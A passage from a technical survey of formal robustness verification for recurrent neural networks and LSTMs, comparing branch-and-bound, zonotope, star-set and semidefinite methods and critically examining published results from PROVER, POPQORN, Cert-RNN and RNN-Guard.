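A cut restricts the inputs as well as the neuron. Suppose $z=x_1+x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the verifier is computing a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Without a cut, the lower line 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. In the branch $z\ge 0$, the verifier can replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z$, which is exact there. But if it then minimises $x_1+x_2$ over the full input range, it gets −2 at $x_1=x_2=-1$, a point outside this branch.

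The procedure that Lin and Hong describe narrows the range of the split neuron and recomputes what follows, but it back-substitutes without adding any condition on the inputs. Akinwande and colleagues warn that, for this reason, simple neuron splits may fail to tighten linear bounds.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve the problem with Lagrange multipliers. For a cut that requires $z\ge 0$, the verifier subtracts $\beta z$ from the lower bound, with $\beta\ge 0$. Inside the branch, this can only lower the bound, so the result remains valid. In the example,

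$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge z-\beta z=(1-\beta)(x_1+x_2)\ge -2\,|1-\beta| ,$$

and $\beta=1$ recovers the exact bound of 0. The verifier adjusts one multiplier per cut by gradient ascent, together with the slopes of the ReLU lines. Every non-negative value is sound, so it can stop at any time.

Splitting gives large gains on feed-forward ReLU networks. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, plain back-substitution certified 15.8% of 1,000 images, and a method that relaxes several neurons jointly certified 59.8%. Beta-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with splitting, certified 72.7% in an average of 7 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no sound method could exceed 73.2%. The convex relaxation barrier does not limit splitting in the same way, because it applies to fixed pre-activation ranges and each split changes them.

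### Branching on products

Shi and colleagues' GenBaB framework extends this approach to sigmoid, tanh, products and other non-linear functions. It splits the range of an input to a non-linear function, rather than the function itself. This suits an LSTM because the cell state $c_t$ enters both a tanh and the next step's product with the forget gate, so splitting its range once tightens both relaxations.

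To choose a cut, GenBaB estimates the final bound that each candidate would produce. A full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB saves linear bounds on each quantity in terms of the network's input during the first verification attempt. For each candidate cut, it recalculates only the relaxations of the functions that the quantity enters directly, carries the bound back to that quantity, and then substitutes the saved bounds to express the result in terms of the input. Unlike an attribution score, this estimate accounts for how loose each relaxation is and how it affects the margin.

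GenBaB computes the cutting points in advance. For each type of function, it goes through possible ranges between −5 and 5 and stores in a table the cutting point that minimises the total gap between the upper and lower bounds. If a quantity enters several functions, GenBaB adds up their gaps. During verification, it looks up the closest stored range, or cuts in the middle if the table has no valid cutting point. Building the table for an LSTM took 761 seconds, but this is needed only once per model.

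This is Lin and Hong's criterion, so it has the same theoretical weakness. In practice, the cutting point seems to matter much less than the choice of neuron, at least for S-shaped functions. Shi and colleagues tested six feed-forward sigmoid and tanh networks on 100 images each. With an older selection rule and cuts in the middle, they certified 180 of the 600 cases. Their new selection rule raised this to 251, and the stored cutting points added only 4. For networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the cutting points mattered more, raising the total from 169 to 186 of 300.

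For LSTMs, Shi and colleagues gave each input a time limit of 300 seconds. The table shows how many inputs each method certified and how many an attack failed to rule out.

| Network | PROVER | Optimised bounds, no splitting | GenBaB | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

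The CIFAR-10 numbers are low partly because Shi and colleagues removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. On MNIST, 19 of the 21 extra certificates compared with PROVER come from better bounds and only 2 from splitting. The better bounds use the two-step treatment of gate products, with an optimised weight between the two planes for $xy$.

Splitting helped far more in vision transformers, which also contain many products. On four of these networks, it raised the number of verified inputs from 22 to 242, out of the 300 that the attack had not broken. Shi and colleagues do not explain why LSTMs gained so little. One possible reason is that GenBaB updates only the range of the neuron it splits and leaves the others unchanged to save time. A split at an early step then loses much of its benefit, because the relaxations at later steps still use the old, wide ranges. Lin and Hong recompute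 the later ranges but leave out the constraint, which GenBaB includes.

### When splitting is complete

Splitting can be complete for an unrolled ReLU network of fixed length, because the network is linear in each branch once the verifier has split every unit whose sign is uncertain. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with their multipliers settles every such verification problem, given enough time.

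Back-substitution without the constraints is incomplete, even if the verifier cuts every unit. Some combinations of cuts contradict each other, so no input belongs to the branch, but without the constraints the verifier cannot detect this, and its lower bound may stay negative. With the multipliers, the lower bound in an empty branch grows without limit, so the branch passes. Lin and Hong's method is incomplete also because it stops after a fixed number of cuts.

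With tanh, sigmoid or products, no finite number of cuts makes the relaxation exact. Splitting can still settle most questions. If the smallest true margin is above zero, cutting the input set into small enough boxes will prove it, because the bounds on each box approach the true values. If some allowed input has a negative margin, a fine enough search will find such an input. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the search may never end.

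This fits the result of Isac and colleagues that decidability is no longer an open question once a small error is allowed. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), if an activation function coincides with a non-linear polynomial on some interval, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

This kind of completeness is far from practical use, even for a single gate product. For $xy$, halving the range of either factor halves the average gap between the product and its best plane. Reducing the gap to below 1% of its original size everywhere therefore takes seven rounds of cuts, or 128 branches. An LSTM can contain more than a thousand such products.

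## Zonotopes, star sets and semidefinite bounds

PROVER and POPQORN work backwards from the margin. A verifier can also work forwards by keeping a set that contains every state the network can reach and updating it at each time step. Zonotopes and star sets both suit this approach. Semidefinite programming instead bounds how much the output can change relative to any change in the input.

### One update with a zonotope

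A zonotope describes the state as a centre plus a sum of error terms:

$$h=a_0+\sum_i a_i e_i,\qquad -1\le e_i\le 1.$$

Each $e_i$ is an unknown number, and the vector $a_i$ gives its effect on every unit. Entry $k$ of the state therefore ranges over $a_{0k}\pm\sum_i|a_{ik}|$. Several units can share an unknown, so a zonotope can represent how they vary together, whereas interval arithmetic gives each unit its own unknown.

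Du and colleagues illustrate Cert-RNN with a tanh network that has two units and starts from a zero state. The input entries are 1 and −1, and each may change by up to 1. The pre-activations are

$$y_1=-2+2e_2,\qquad y_2=3+e_1-e_2.$$

This step is exact, because a linear map only changes the coefficients. For the tanh, the verifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds a new error term to cover the strip between them:

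$$h_1=-0.768+0.500e_2+0.269e_3,\qquad h_2=0.952+0.060e_1-0.060e_2+0.072e_4.$$

Both units still depend on $e_2$, so the zonotope keeps that relationship between them. It loses any relationship between the two tanh errors, because the new terms $e_3$ and $e_4$ are independent.

The published example leaves out the centres of the strips. It puts the second output, $h_2+1$, between 0.988 and 1.370, but that output is 1.995 for the unperturbed input. The corrected ranges are −1.536 to 0 for the first output and 1.762 to 2.143 for the second, so the certificate still holds.

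In a plain network, every step adds one error term per unit, and the next update multiplies all the accumulated terms by $W_h$. The total work therefore grows with the square of the sequence length, as it does in full back-substitution. Back-substitution gives the same bounds as a zonotope if it uses the same parallel lines at every unit, because both methods carry each unit's error to the output with the same coefficient. A zonotope therefore keeps the cancellation between paths that the forward mode of Xu and colleagues loses, but it requires each unit's upper and lower lines to have the same slope.

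### Parallel planes for gate products

Cert-RNN uses the slope of the chord between the two ends of the tanh curve. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier for feed-forward networks, uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends. On the interval from −1 to 1, DeepZ's lines are those from the introductory tanh example, with offsets of ±0.342. Cert-RNN's chord slope reduces the offsets to ±0.082. The chord slope is still not the best choice when the interval crosses zero, since a slope of 0.816 gives ±0.055 on this interval.

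For a plain product $xy$, Du and colleagues prove that the closest parallel planes are the midway plane described earlier for transformers and the same plane raised by $2r_xr_y$. These enclose no more volume than the best pair of planes that need not be parallel. But their tilt is fixed, so the verifier cannot adapt it to the other terms in the margin.

A simpler version, Cert-RNN-Pre, relaxes the sigmoid and the tanh separately and then their product, which adds three error terms per gate product. The full version encloses $\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y)$ directly and adds only one. Its formulas cover nine cases, depending on whether the ranges of $x$ and $y$ are positive, negative or mixed. When both are positive, the slopes are the averages of the chord slopes along opposite edges:

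$$A=\frac{(\sigma(u_x)-\sigma(l_x))(\tanh u_y+\tanh l_y)}{2(u_x-l_x)},\qquad
B=\frac{(\sigma(u_x)+\sigma(l_x))(\tanh u_y-\tanh l_y)}{2(u_y-l_y)}.$$

The lower plane passes through two opposite corners, and the upper plane is tangent to the surface. Du and colleagues describe the surface as concave in this case, but it is a saddle near $x=0$ and near $y=0$, so a tangent plane can fall below it. If $x$ and $y$ both range from 0 to 0.5, the printed formula gives an upper plane that lies 0.006 below the product at the corner $(0.5,0.5)$. A verifier that used this formula unchanged could certify an input that is not robust. The proof for this case covers only the lower plane. Keeping the slopes and computing both offsets with PROVER's exact correction would fix the problem.

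Cert-RNN bounds $\sigma(x)\cdot y$ with a pair of planes, using three cases for the sign of $y$. When $y$ can take either sign, it sets the slope in $x$ to zero. For $x$ between −2 and 2 and $y$ between −1 and 1, this gives the planes $0.5y\pm0.381$, which are optimal by volume. If $y$ ranges from −1 to 2, Cert-RNN's planes are 1.52 apart, while the parallel planes $0.095x+0.5y\pm0.571$ are 1.14 apart.

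### Cert-RNN against POPQORN

Du and colleagues tested both verifiers on digits recorded as pen strokes, allowing the attacker to change one frame. An input's certified radius is the smallest radius certified for any of its frames. All networks in the table have 32 units.

| Network | Frames | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN time (min) | Cert-RNN time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
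| Plain | 14 | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.44 | 13.44 |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM | 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

For LSTMs, Cert-RNN's main gain over POPQORN is speed. It is about 17 to 19 times faster because it computes the planes from formulas instead of searching for them. Its radius is 23% larger with one frame but only 2% to 4% larger with four or seven. On plain networks, the radii grow more, but Cert-RNN is slower than POPQORN, which Du and colleagues attribute to POPQORN's parallel implementation.

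The paper attributes the larger radii to POPQORN's reliance on interval arithmetic, which it says loses the relationships between variables. This can't be the main reason, since POPQORN's back-substitution also tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. The experiment doesn't show what the main reason is.

Cert-RNN-Pre is about three to four times faster again, but its radii, 0.0132 with one frame and 0.0031 with seven, are smaller than POPQORN's. In Paulsen and Wang's film review test, by contrast, bounding the factors separately matched POPQORN. The fixed tilt of the zonotope's planes may partly explain the difference.

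Du and colleagues also use the radii to find the words that matter most to a classifier of toxic comments. One comment begins "this is a stupid idea". Among these five words, "stupid" has the smallest radius, 0.0178, but "this" and "idea" have nearly the same radius, 0.0183. The last of the twelve words that follow has a radius of 0.0564. Errors from early words pass through more updates, so position probably explains much of the ranking.

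### RNN-Guard adds a box

The zonotope in the example lets $h_1$ fall to −1.536, although tanh never goes below −1. RNN-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, removes such values by keeping a box alongside the zonotope. The box stores the lowest and highest value of each unit, and the true state must lie in both sets. (The printed formula for the box omits the tanh, apparently by mistake.)

At the next update, the verifier applies the linear map to both sets and uses the tighter range for each unit. Suppose the next pre-activation equals $h_1$. The zonotope alone gives the range −1.536 to 0, on which the parallel lines around tanh are 0.19 apart. The box shortens the range to about −1 to 0, which reduces the distance to 0.08. The verifier then builds a new box from the tightened range, so only the zonotope carries relationships from one step to the next.

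For gate products, RNN-Guard uses Cert-RNN's planes with the tightened ranges and a box around the product. On film reviews, this raised the certified share from 6.8% to 14.8% for a 32-unit LSTM, in the same running time. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.4% to 17.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs gain more because they contain more non-linear functions. On longer restaurant and shop reviews, the box added 12% to 21% to the running time.

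In these results, the attacker can change every frame at once. A certificate for this case also covers attacks on any single frame, but a single-frame certificate doesn't cover attacks on every frame. Ko and colleagues certified LSTMs with every frame perturbed in 2019, and Du and colleagues included a small test of this kind in 2021, though Zhang and colleagues later called RNN-Guard the first certified defence against attacks on many frames. In Du and colleagues' test, allowing changes to every frame reduced Cert-RNN's radius for the plain network from 0.0157 to 0.0126 with 2 frames, and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 with 14.

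RNN-Guard can also train networks to be easier to certify by adding the worst loss in the output set to the ordinary loss. For an LSTM with 32 units on film reviews, this raised the share of reviews certified at $\epsilon=0.03$ from 0.4% to 65.3%, while accuracy fell from 75.2% to 73.9%. One pass through the training data took almost an hour instead of 9 seconds.

Some of the results for these trained networks contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also attacked them with a tool that searches through combinations of known attack methods. A certified input should survive every allowed attack, so the share that survives cannot be lower than the certified share. In all eight published comparisons it is. Four of them are:

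| Network (32 units) | Dataset | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Film reviews | 65.3% | 61.4% |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 65.3% | 56.8% |
| GRU | Film reviews | 64.6% | 57.9% |
| Plain | Toxic comments | 76.4% | 36.6% |

If both tests used the same networks, inputs and perturbation size, at least 40% of the toxic comment inputs were both certified and successfully attacked. Either the attack exceeded the allowed perturbation, the tests differed in some other way, or some certificates were false. The faulty plane formula cannot explain the largest conflict, because plain networks have no gate products. Until someone resolves this conflict, RNN-Guard's certified shares deserve caution. The duplicated scores that Lin and colleagues list for RNN-Guard as a baseline are a separate problem.

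### Star sets keep the constraints

A zonotope allows its error terms to take any values between −1 and 1. A star set can also impose linear constraints on them:

$$h=c+\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad C\alpha\le d.$$

This form can represent any bounded convex polyhedron, so the set need not be symmetric. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses star sets to verify plain recurrent networks with ReLU activations.

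The linear part of the update applies $W_h$ to the old star and $W_x$ to the star for the new frame, then adds the results. The new star has the variables and constraints of both. The verifier then processes the ReLU units one at a time. If a unit's input range crosses zero, the exact method splits the star in two. One part gains the constraint that the input is non-negative, and the unit's value stays the same. The other gains the opposite constraint, and the unit's value becomes zero.

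Suppose $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha_1)$ and the next pre-activation is $h_1+0.25\alpha_2-0.5$, with both variables between −1 and 1. The first ReLU creates two stars:

- Where $\alpha_1\ge0$, the pre-activation is $\alpha_1+0.25\alpha_2-0.5$. It can still take either sign, so this star splits again, along the line $\alpha_1+0.25\alpha_2=0.5$.
- Where $\alpha_1<0$, the pre-activation is $0.25\alpha_2-0.5$. It is always negative, so the output is zero and no split is necessary.

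The three final stars contain exactly the outputs that the network can produce. Each star also stores which inputs lead to it, information that neuron splitting loses when it leaves out the constraints.

The exact method is sound and complete for these networks, but it can produce up to $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ steps with $n$ hidden units and $p$ output units. Tran and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate version, which keeps a single star by enclosing each uncertain ReLU in its triangle. To find a unit's range, the verifier can solve two linear programmes or use a faster estimate based only on the bounds of the variables. Even with exact ranges for each star, this version is still limited by the convex relaxation barrier, but it keeps all three sides of the triangle and so does not have to choose one lower line in advance.

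Tran and colleagues report that the exact version of their method is 10 times faster than earlier verifiers for recurrent networks, and the approximate version 100 to 5,000 times faster. They emphasise that their method does not unroll the network into a large feed-forward one, but the star still gains variables and constraints with every frame, so the amount of computation depends on sequence length. An earlier star method by Tran and others gave better robustness bounds than DeepZ and DeepPoly on feed-forward image classifiers.

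The exact method works only for piecewise linear activation functions. An LSTM would need an enclosure for each gate product, with the same choice of planes as before.

### Bounding the change between two runs

Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound the Lipschitz constant of a plain recurrent network. A number $L$ is a valid bound if

$$\|f(v')-f(v)\|_2\le L\,\|v'-v\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. Here $v$ contains all the frames and the starting state, and $f(v)$ is the output after the last step.

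Write $\Delta$ for the difference between two runs of the network. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so a unit's output moves in the same direction as its pre-activation and by no more. One quadratic inequality expresses both facts:

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta y-\Delta h)\ge 0.$$

The verifier multiplies this inequality by a non-negative number $\lambda$ for each unit at each step and adds up the results. It then looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which

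$$\|W_{\text{out}}\Delta h_N\|^2-\rho\left(\|\Delta x\|^2+\|\Delta h_0\|^2\right)+2\sum_{t,r}\lambda_{t,r}\,\Delta h_{t,r}(\Delta y_{t,r}-\Delta h_{t,r})\le 0$$

holds for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, including ones that no network run would produce. In any real pair of runs the sum is non-negative, so the rest of the expression cannot be positive. This makes $L=\sqrt{\rho}$ a valid bound.

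Each $\Delta y$ is linear in the previous state and the current frame, so the left side is a quadratic form, which a matrix can represent. The form is never positive exactly when this matrix is negative semidefinite. Minimising $\rho$ under this condition is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that solvers can solve to the global optimum. For a single unit with output $w\tanh(ax)$, the optimum is $\lambda=w^2$ and $L=|wa|$, and this bound is exact.

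The method treats the linear parts of the network jointly, so it would be exact for the rotating example where interval arithmetic fails. But it does not track how the slopes of different units are related. For $\tanh(x)-\tanh(x)$, the constraints allow one unit to have slope 1 and the other slope 0, so the method gives $L=1$ although the output never changes. With $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the resulting output bound is ±0.5, while the widest of the earlier linear bounds was ±0.138.

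### From a global bound to a certificate

Hamelbeck and Schiffer predict water levels rather than labels, so they guarantee that an input error of size $\delta$ changes the prediction by at most $L\delta$. For a classifier, one can replace $W_{\text{out}}$ with the difference between its rows for the true label and a rival. If the margin at the original input is $m$ and $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for this score difference, the label cannot change to that rival while the total $\ell_2$ distortion is below $m/L$.

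Converting this $\ell_2$ guarantee to another norm can weaken it considerably. If each of an image's 784 pixels may change by up to $\epsilon$, the $\ell_2$ distortion can reach $28\epsilon$, so the certified radius in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is only $m/(28L)$.

The bound $L$ holds for every input, so the verifier computes it once for each network and sequence length. Certifying an input then requires only its margin and a division. But $L$ must also cover the most sensitive inputs, even if the input being certified is far from them. A certificate computed specifically for one input can use much narrower slope limits. If a pre-activation stays between 1 and 1.2, for example, the slope of tanh lies between about 0.31 and 0.42 rather than between 0 and 1.

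Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried narrowing the range of slopes by restricting every input to between −1 and 1, but this reduced the bound by only 1.1% on average. That range still covers all normalised inputs, including those that put units near zero, where tanh is steepest. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would gain from restricting inputs to a small region around one input.

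### Tightness and sequence length

The test system was a simulated row of three water tanks, each draining into the next. The networks received the inflows and predicted the water levels. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks and compared the certified bound with the largest sensitivity that a gradient search found, for sequences of up to 100 steps.

For sequences of length 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the value from the search. The gap grew with length and levelled off at about 30%. The sensitivity fell over roughly the first ten steps and then stayed nearly constant, as the effect of the starting state faded. Random sampling with ten million pairs of inputs underestimated the sensitivity more and more as the sequences grew longer.

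These networks are favourable cases because training continued until the spectral norm of $W_h$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, was below 1. Since tanh never increases a difference, the difference between two states then shrinks at every step unless the inputs at that step also differ. The 30% gap may not hold for networks without this restriction.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer give no solving times, but we can estimate how the work grows from the size of the matrix. With $m$ inputs per frame, $n$ units and $N$ steps, it has $mN+n(N+1)$ rows. For 3 inputs and 32 units, that is 67 rows at length 1 and 3,532 at length 100. Factorising a dense matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size, so doubling the length of a long sequence multiplies this part of the work by about eight, unless the solver exploits the matrix's many zeros. Bounding every output, rather than only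 the last, requires a separate programme for each length up to $N$.

Extending the method to LSTMs would require new constraints for the gate products. The slope of $xy$ in the direction of $x$ is $y$, which has no fixed bounds, unlike the slope of tanh. The cell state can grow with the length of the sequence, so the verifier would first have to bound its range.

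## How the methods compare in tightness and speed

The star-set and semidefinite methods described above handle only plain recurrent networks, so the comparison on LSTMs is between verifiers that enclose gate products with planes. Ryou and colleagues tested two of these on the same network and images. PROVER, which finds its planes by linear programming, was both tighter and faster than POPQORN, which uses gradient descent. However, the test was small, and the way the planes are chosen may not explain the whole difference.

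### PROVER against POPQORN

Ryou and colleagues compared two versions of PROVER with POPQORN on a one-layer LSTM with 32 units, which reads an MNIST image in 7 slices and classifies 96.5% of test images correctly. They tested only ten correctly classified images, drawn at random, because POPQORN is slow. They perturbed one slice at a time in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and found each certified radius by binary search. Both versions of PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN whichever slice was perturbed, and the version with learned weights certified larger radii than the one with single planes.

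The running times are for the first slice, where a perturbation passes through every time step:

| Verifier | Average time per image | Speed relative to POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| PROVER, single planes | 65 s | 33 times faster |
| PROVER, learned weights | 348 s | 6 times faster |
| POPQORN | 2,160 s | – |

An LSTM of this size has up to 672 gate products, so finding a radius took about 0.1 seconds per product with single planes, 0.5 with learned weights and 3.2 with POPQORN. These times include every trial value of $\epsilon$ in the binary search. Learned weights took 5.4 times as long as single planes. They require five planes for each bound instead of one, so the extra linear programmes could account for most of the difference.

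Ten images are enough to show a large, consistent difference when every method is tested on the same ones. But the test used only one small network, and PROVER's own team ran it. POPQORN's result also depends on how long its gradient search runs, since fewer steps would make it faster but its planes looser.

The two verifiers also differ in more than how they find planes. POPQORN bounds the two scores separately, while PROVER bounds their difference, which could give PROVER larger radii even if both used the same planes. Using POPQORN's planes in PROVER's back-substitution would separate this effect from that of the planes.

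Teams have measured very different running times for POPQORN. Ryou and colleagues measured 36 minutes with 7 frames on a Tesla V100, which is longer than Ko and colleagues needed with 14 frames on older hardware. One possible reason is that a GPU can search for the planes of many inputs at once, but not if images are run one at a time. Du and colleagues measured far longer times than either.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a later framework, apparently Cert-RNN, as at least 19 times faster than POPQORN, but 19 is about the highest ratio that Du and colleagues measured.

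### Width, depth and sequence length

For the other MNIST tests, Ryou and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel in every slice by up to 0.01. They tried to certify the first 100 correctly classified images and repeated each test three times. The last column shows the running time divided by the number of gate products.

| Frames | Units | Layers | Single planes | Learned weights | Time, learned weights | Time per product |
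|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s | 38 ms |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s | 38 ms |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s | 37 ms |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s | 35 ms |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s | 34 ms |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s | 48 ms |

With 4 frames, the time per product hardly changes with width or depth. Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the size of the recurrent weight matrices, so if back-substitution took most of the time, the total time should have more than doubled. At these sizes, PROVER probably spends most of its time on work it does separately for each product, such as finding planes.

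The 7-frame network takes longer per product because back-substitution has to cover more time steps and the search stops early only if it finds a proof. Verification fails for more than a third of the images on this network, and each failure uses the full 100 gradient steps for at least one rival label.

The 32-second time is for a single value of $\epsilon$. The 348-second time in the comparison with POPQORN is about 11 times as long, which is consistent with a binary search of about ten trials.

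Learned weights help more as the perturbation grows. On the two-layer network, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.013 reduced the share certified with single planes from 73% to 39%. With learned weights, the share fell only from 92% to 89%.

### Why learned weights help more in deep networks

Learned weights raise the certified share by 2 percentage points with one layer and by 30 with three. Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network gives the search more weights to adjust, and so more combinations that might prove robustness. Single planes can't be adjusted, so their errors pass from layer to layer.

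In a stacked LSTM, each layer's hidden states are the next layer's inputs, so the bound on the margin passes through the planes of every layer. The decline with single planes occurs because the linear programme sets the tilt of each of these planes without using the coefficients from the layers above. Learned weights can change the tilts in an upper layer so that more of the terms it passes down cancel.

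However, the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. Each added layer also adds relaxation errors, and its weights can at most undo them. The 7-frame network has 672 gate products and the two-layer network has 768, so the search has almost as many weights to adjust in the first as in the second. Yet learned weights add 7 points on the 7-frame network and 19 on the two-layer network.

The rise from 91% to 95% with depth may not need an explanation. It is a difference of four images out of 100, and the three networks were trained separately, so the deeper ones may just be more robust. The clearer finding is that learned weights prevent the decline seen with single planes.

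It is less clear why they help so little with longer sequences. Shi and colleagues certified 82 of 100 images on the 7-frame network with optimised linear bounds and no splitting, so linear bounds can do better there than PROVER does. Part of the shortfall must therefore come from PROVER's five candidate planes or its search for weights.

The search settings suggest that PROVER may select planes more than it blends them. Ryou and colleagues use Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each step, with an initial learning rate of 100. Adam's first step changes each of the numbers $z_k$ behind the weights by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. If a plane is lower than average at the current worst input, its $z_k$ therefore ends up about 200 below those of the better planes, and softmax reduces its weight to almost zero. After 100 steps the learning rate is still about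 13, so most products may end up using only one or two of their five planes.

### Speech and motion sensors

Speech classifiers add another source of error, because the recording goes through several processing steps before reaching the LSTM. The program cuts the recording into frames, computes the strength of each frequency with a Fourier transform, squares the results, adds them up within ten frequency bands, and takes logarithms. Linear bounds are exact for every step except the square and the logarithm.

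Ryou and colleagues bound the square on an interval $[l,u]$ by the chord above the curve and the parallel tangent below it:

$$(l+u)\,x-\left(\frac{l+u}{2}\right)^2\;\le\;x^2\;\le\;(l+u)\,x-lu .$$

The gap between these lines is $(u-l)^2/4$. For $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, the gap is 0.01, while interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.81 to 1.21, which is 40 times as wide. Near zero, the lower line is adjusted to keep it from becoming negative. For the logarithm, the chord lies below the curve and the tangent above it.

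The noise level measures the largest change to any sound sample relative to the loudest sample in the recording. A level of −80 dB allows changes of up to one ten-thousandth of the loudest sample, and each additional 20 dB allows changes ten times as large.

The first speech test used the Free Spoken Digit Dataset and a network with two LSTM layers of 32 units, preceded by a layer of 40 ReLU units. The network was 83.6% accurate, and the recordings averaged 14.7 frames. The table shows the share of 100 correctly classified recordings that PROVER certified with single planes, for each way of bounding the square and the logarithm.

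| Noise level | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Intervals discard the relationships between features before the data reach the LSTM, which loosens the bounds more than the intervals' width alone suggests. All ten band energies in a frame come from the same 256 sound samples, and consecutive frames share 56 samples, but the verifier has to allow for combinations of features that no recording could produce. The result also means that better planes for gate products can't make up for a loose bound earlier in the calculation.

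At −70 dB, learned weights certified twice as many recordings as single planes. Verification with learned weights took longer as the noise grew, because the search needed more steps to find a proof.

Google Speech Commands is harder because it has 35 labels, so certifying a recording requires a positive margin over each of the 34 other labels. The network had two LSTM layers of 50 units and 80% accuracy. With learned weights, PROVER certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

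These perturbations are very small. In a 16-bit sound file, the smallest possible change to a sample, one step, is at least 1/32,768 of the loudest sample, or about −90 dB. Noise at −100 dB is less than a third of a step, so the certificates for Google Speech Commands cover changes too small for such a file to store. The certificates for spoken digits cover changes of at most about 3 steps at −80 dB and 10 steps at −70 dB. The speech results show that PROVER can handle a complete speech classifier, but not that the classifier withstands noise a listener might notice.

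The largest network in the experiments recognises six kinds of human activity from motion sensors. It has four LSTM layers of 256 units, reads up to six seconds of data in half-second windows, and is 88% accurate. Learned weights certified more inputs than single planes at every perturbation size.

Verifying the motion-sensor network took less time than verifying either speech network. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to having only five rival labels to rule out. That can't be the only reason, since the spoken-digit network has nine rivals but far fewer gate products per input, about one-thirteenth as many if the half-second windows don't overlap. The search may have found proofs quickly, or the GPU may have processed wide layers more efficiently.

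### Certified shares from different papers

Ranking the methods by the results in their own papers would be misleading. For LSTMs with 7 frames and 32 units, where every frame can change in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Ko and colleagues report that POPQORN certifies an average radius of 0.0165, with a standard deviation of 0.0044. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at least 68% of their inputs have a certified radius above 0.01. On a network of the same size and with the same kind of perturbation, Ryou and colleagues' PROVER certified 63% of inputs at 0.01 with learned weights and 56% with single planes. These figures make POPQORN look tighter than PROVER, but it was looser when both ran on the same network.

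The two teams trained their networks separately, and one network may be more robust than the other. The radius may also mean different things in the two papers. Ko and colleagues define one radius against a single chosen rival class and another against all rival classes, and the first is never smaller than the second. Ryou and colleagues always require proofs against all rival classes.

Other papers differ in further ways:

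- **Perturbed frames.** Cert-RNN's main tests and the contest between PROVER and POPQORN change one frame at a time, while PROVER's scaling tests change all of them.
- **Perturbation size.** A change of 0.01 to a pixel, a change of 0.01 to a number that represents a word and a noise level in decibels have no common scale.
- **Choice of inputs.** Ryou and colleagues take the first 100 correctly classified inputs. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Shi and colleagues kept only images that plain CROWN could not certify.
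- **Time limits.** Shi and colleagues allow each input more than twice as long as Lin and colleagues do.

The same verifier can give very different results on networks with the same layout, as PROVER did in the tests by Lin and colleagues. A fair comparison must therefore use the same trained network, inputs and perturbation set.

### Tests by other teams

Shi and colleagues came closest to independently checking PROVER. They ran it on the original 7-frame network and certified 63 of 100 images, the same share as published. This confirms the published figure for learned weights, but not the comparison with POPQORN. Public code made the check possible, and Ryou and colleagues also archived the software in April 2021.

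α,β-CROWN's 82 certificates on the same network came from its two-step treatment of gate products, with bounds optimised for the margin. Its advantage over PROVER suggests that adapting the bounds to the property can matter more than fitting each gate product closely.

Shi and colleagues chose this network because it was the hardest in PROVER's main experiments, which gave other methods the most room to improve on PROVER's results. They left out the other networks because PROVER already certified more than 90% of the inputs on them. They couldn't include Cert-RNN, DIFFRNN or LinSyn in the comparison because they had not obtained the code.

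LinSyn also uses linear programming, while POPQORN uses gradient descent. In Paulsen and Wang's film review test, LinSyn was only 1.4 times as fast as POPQORN and certified slightly fewer sentences. Its speed advantage may be smaller than PROVER's because LinSyn runs a general solver to check each plane, whereas PROVER uses an exact formula. Another possible cause is that Paulsen and Wang ran both tools on a CPU rather than a GPU, with up to six threads each.

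Each of these teams compared its own verifier with rivals, and a competition with shared benchmarks would reduce the possible bias. α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024, but the competition benchmark that Shi and colleagues use is about power grid operation, not LSTMs.

### The methods side by side

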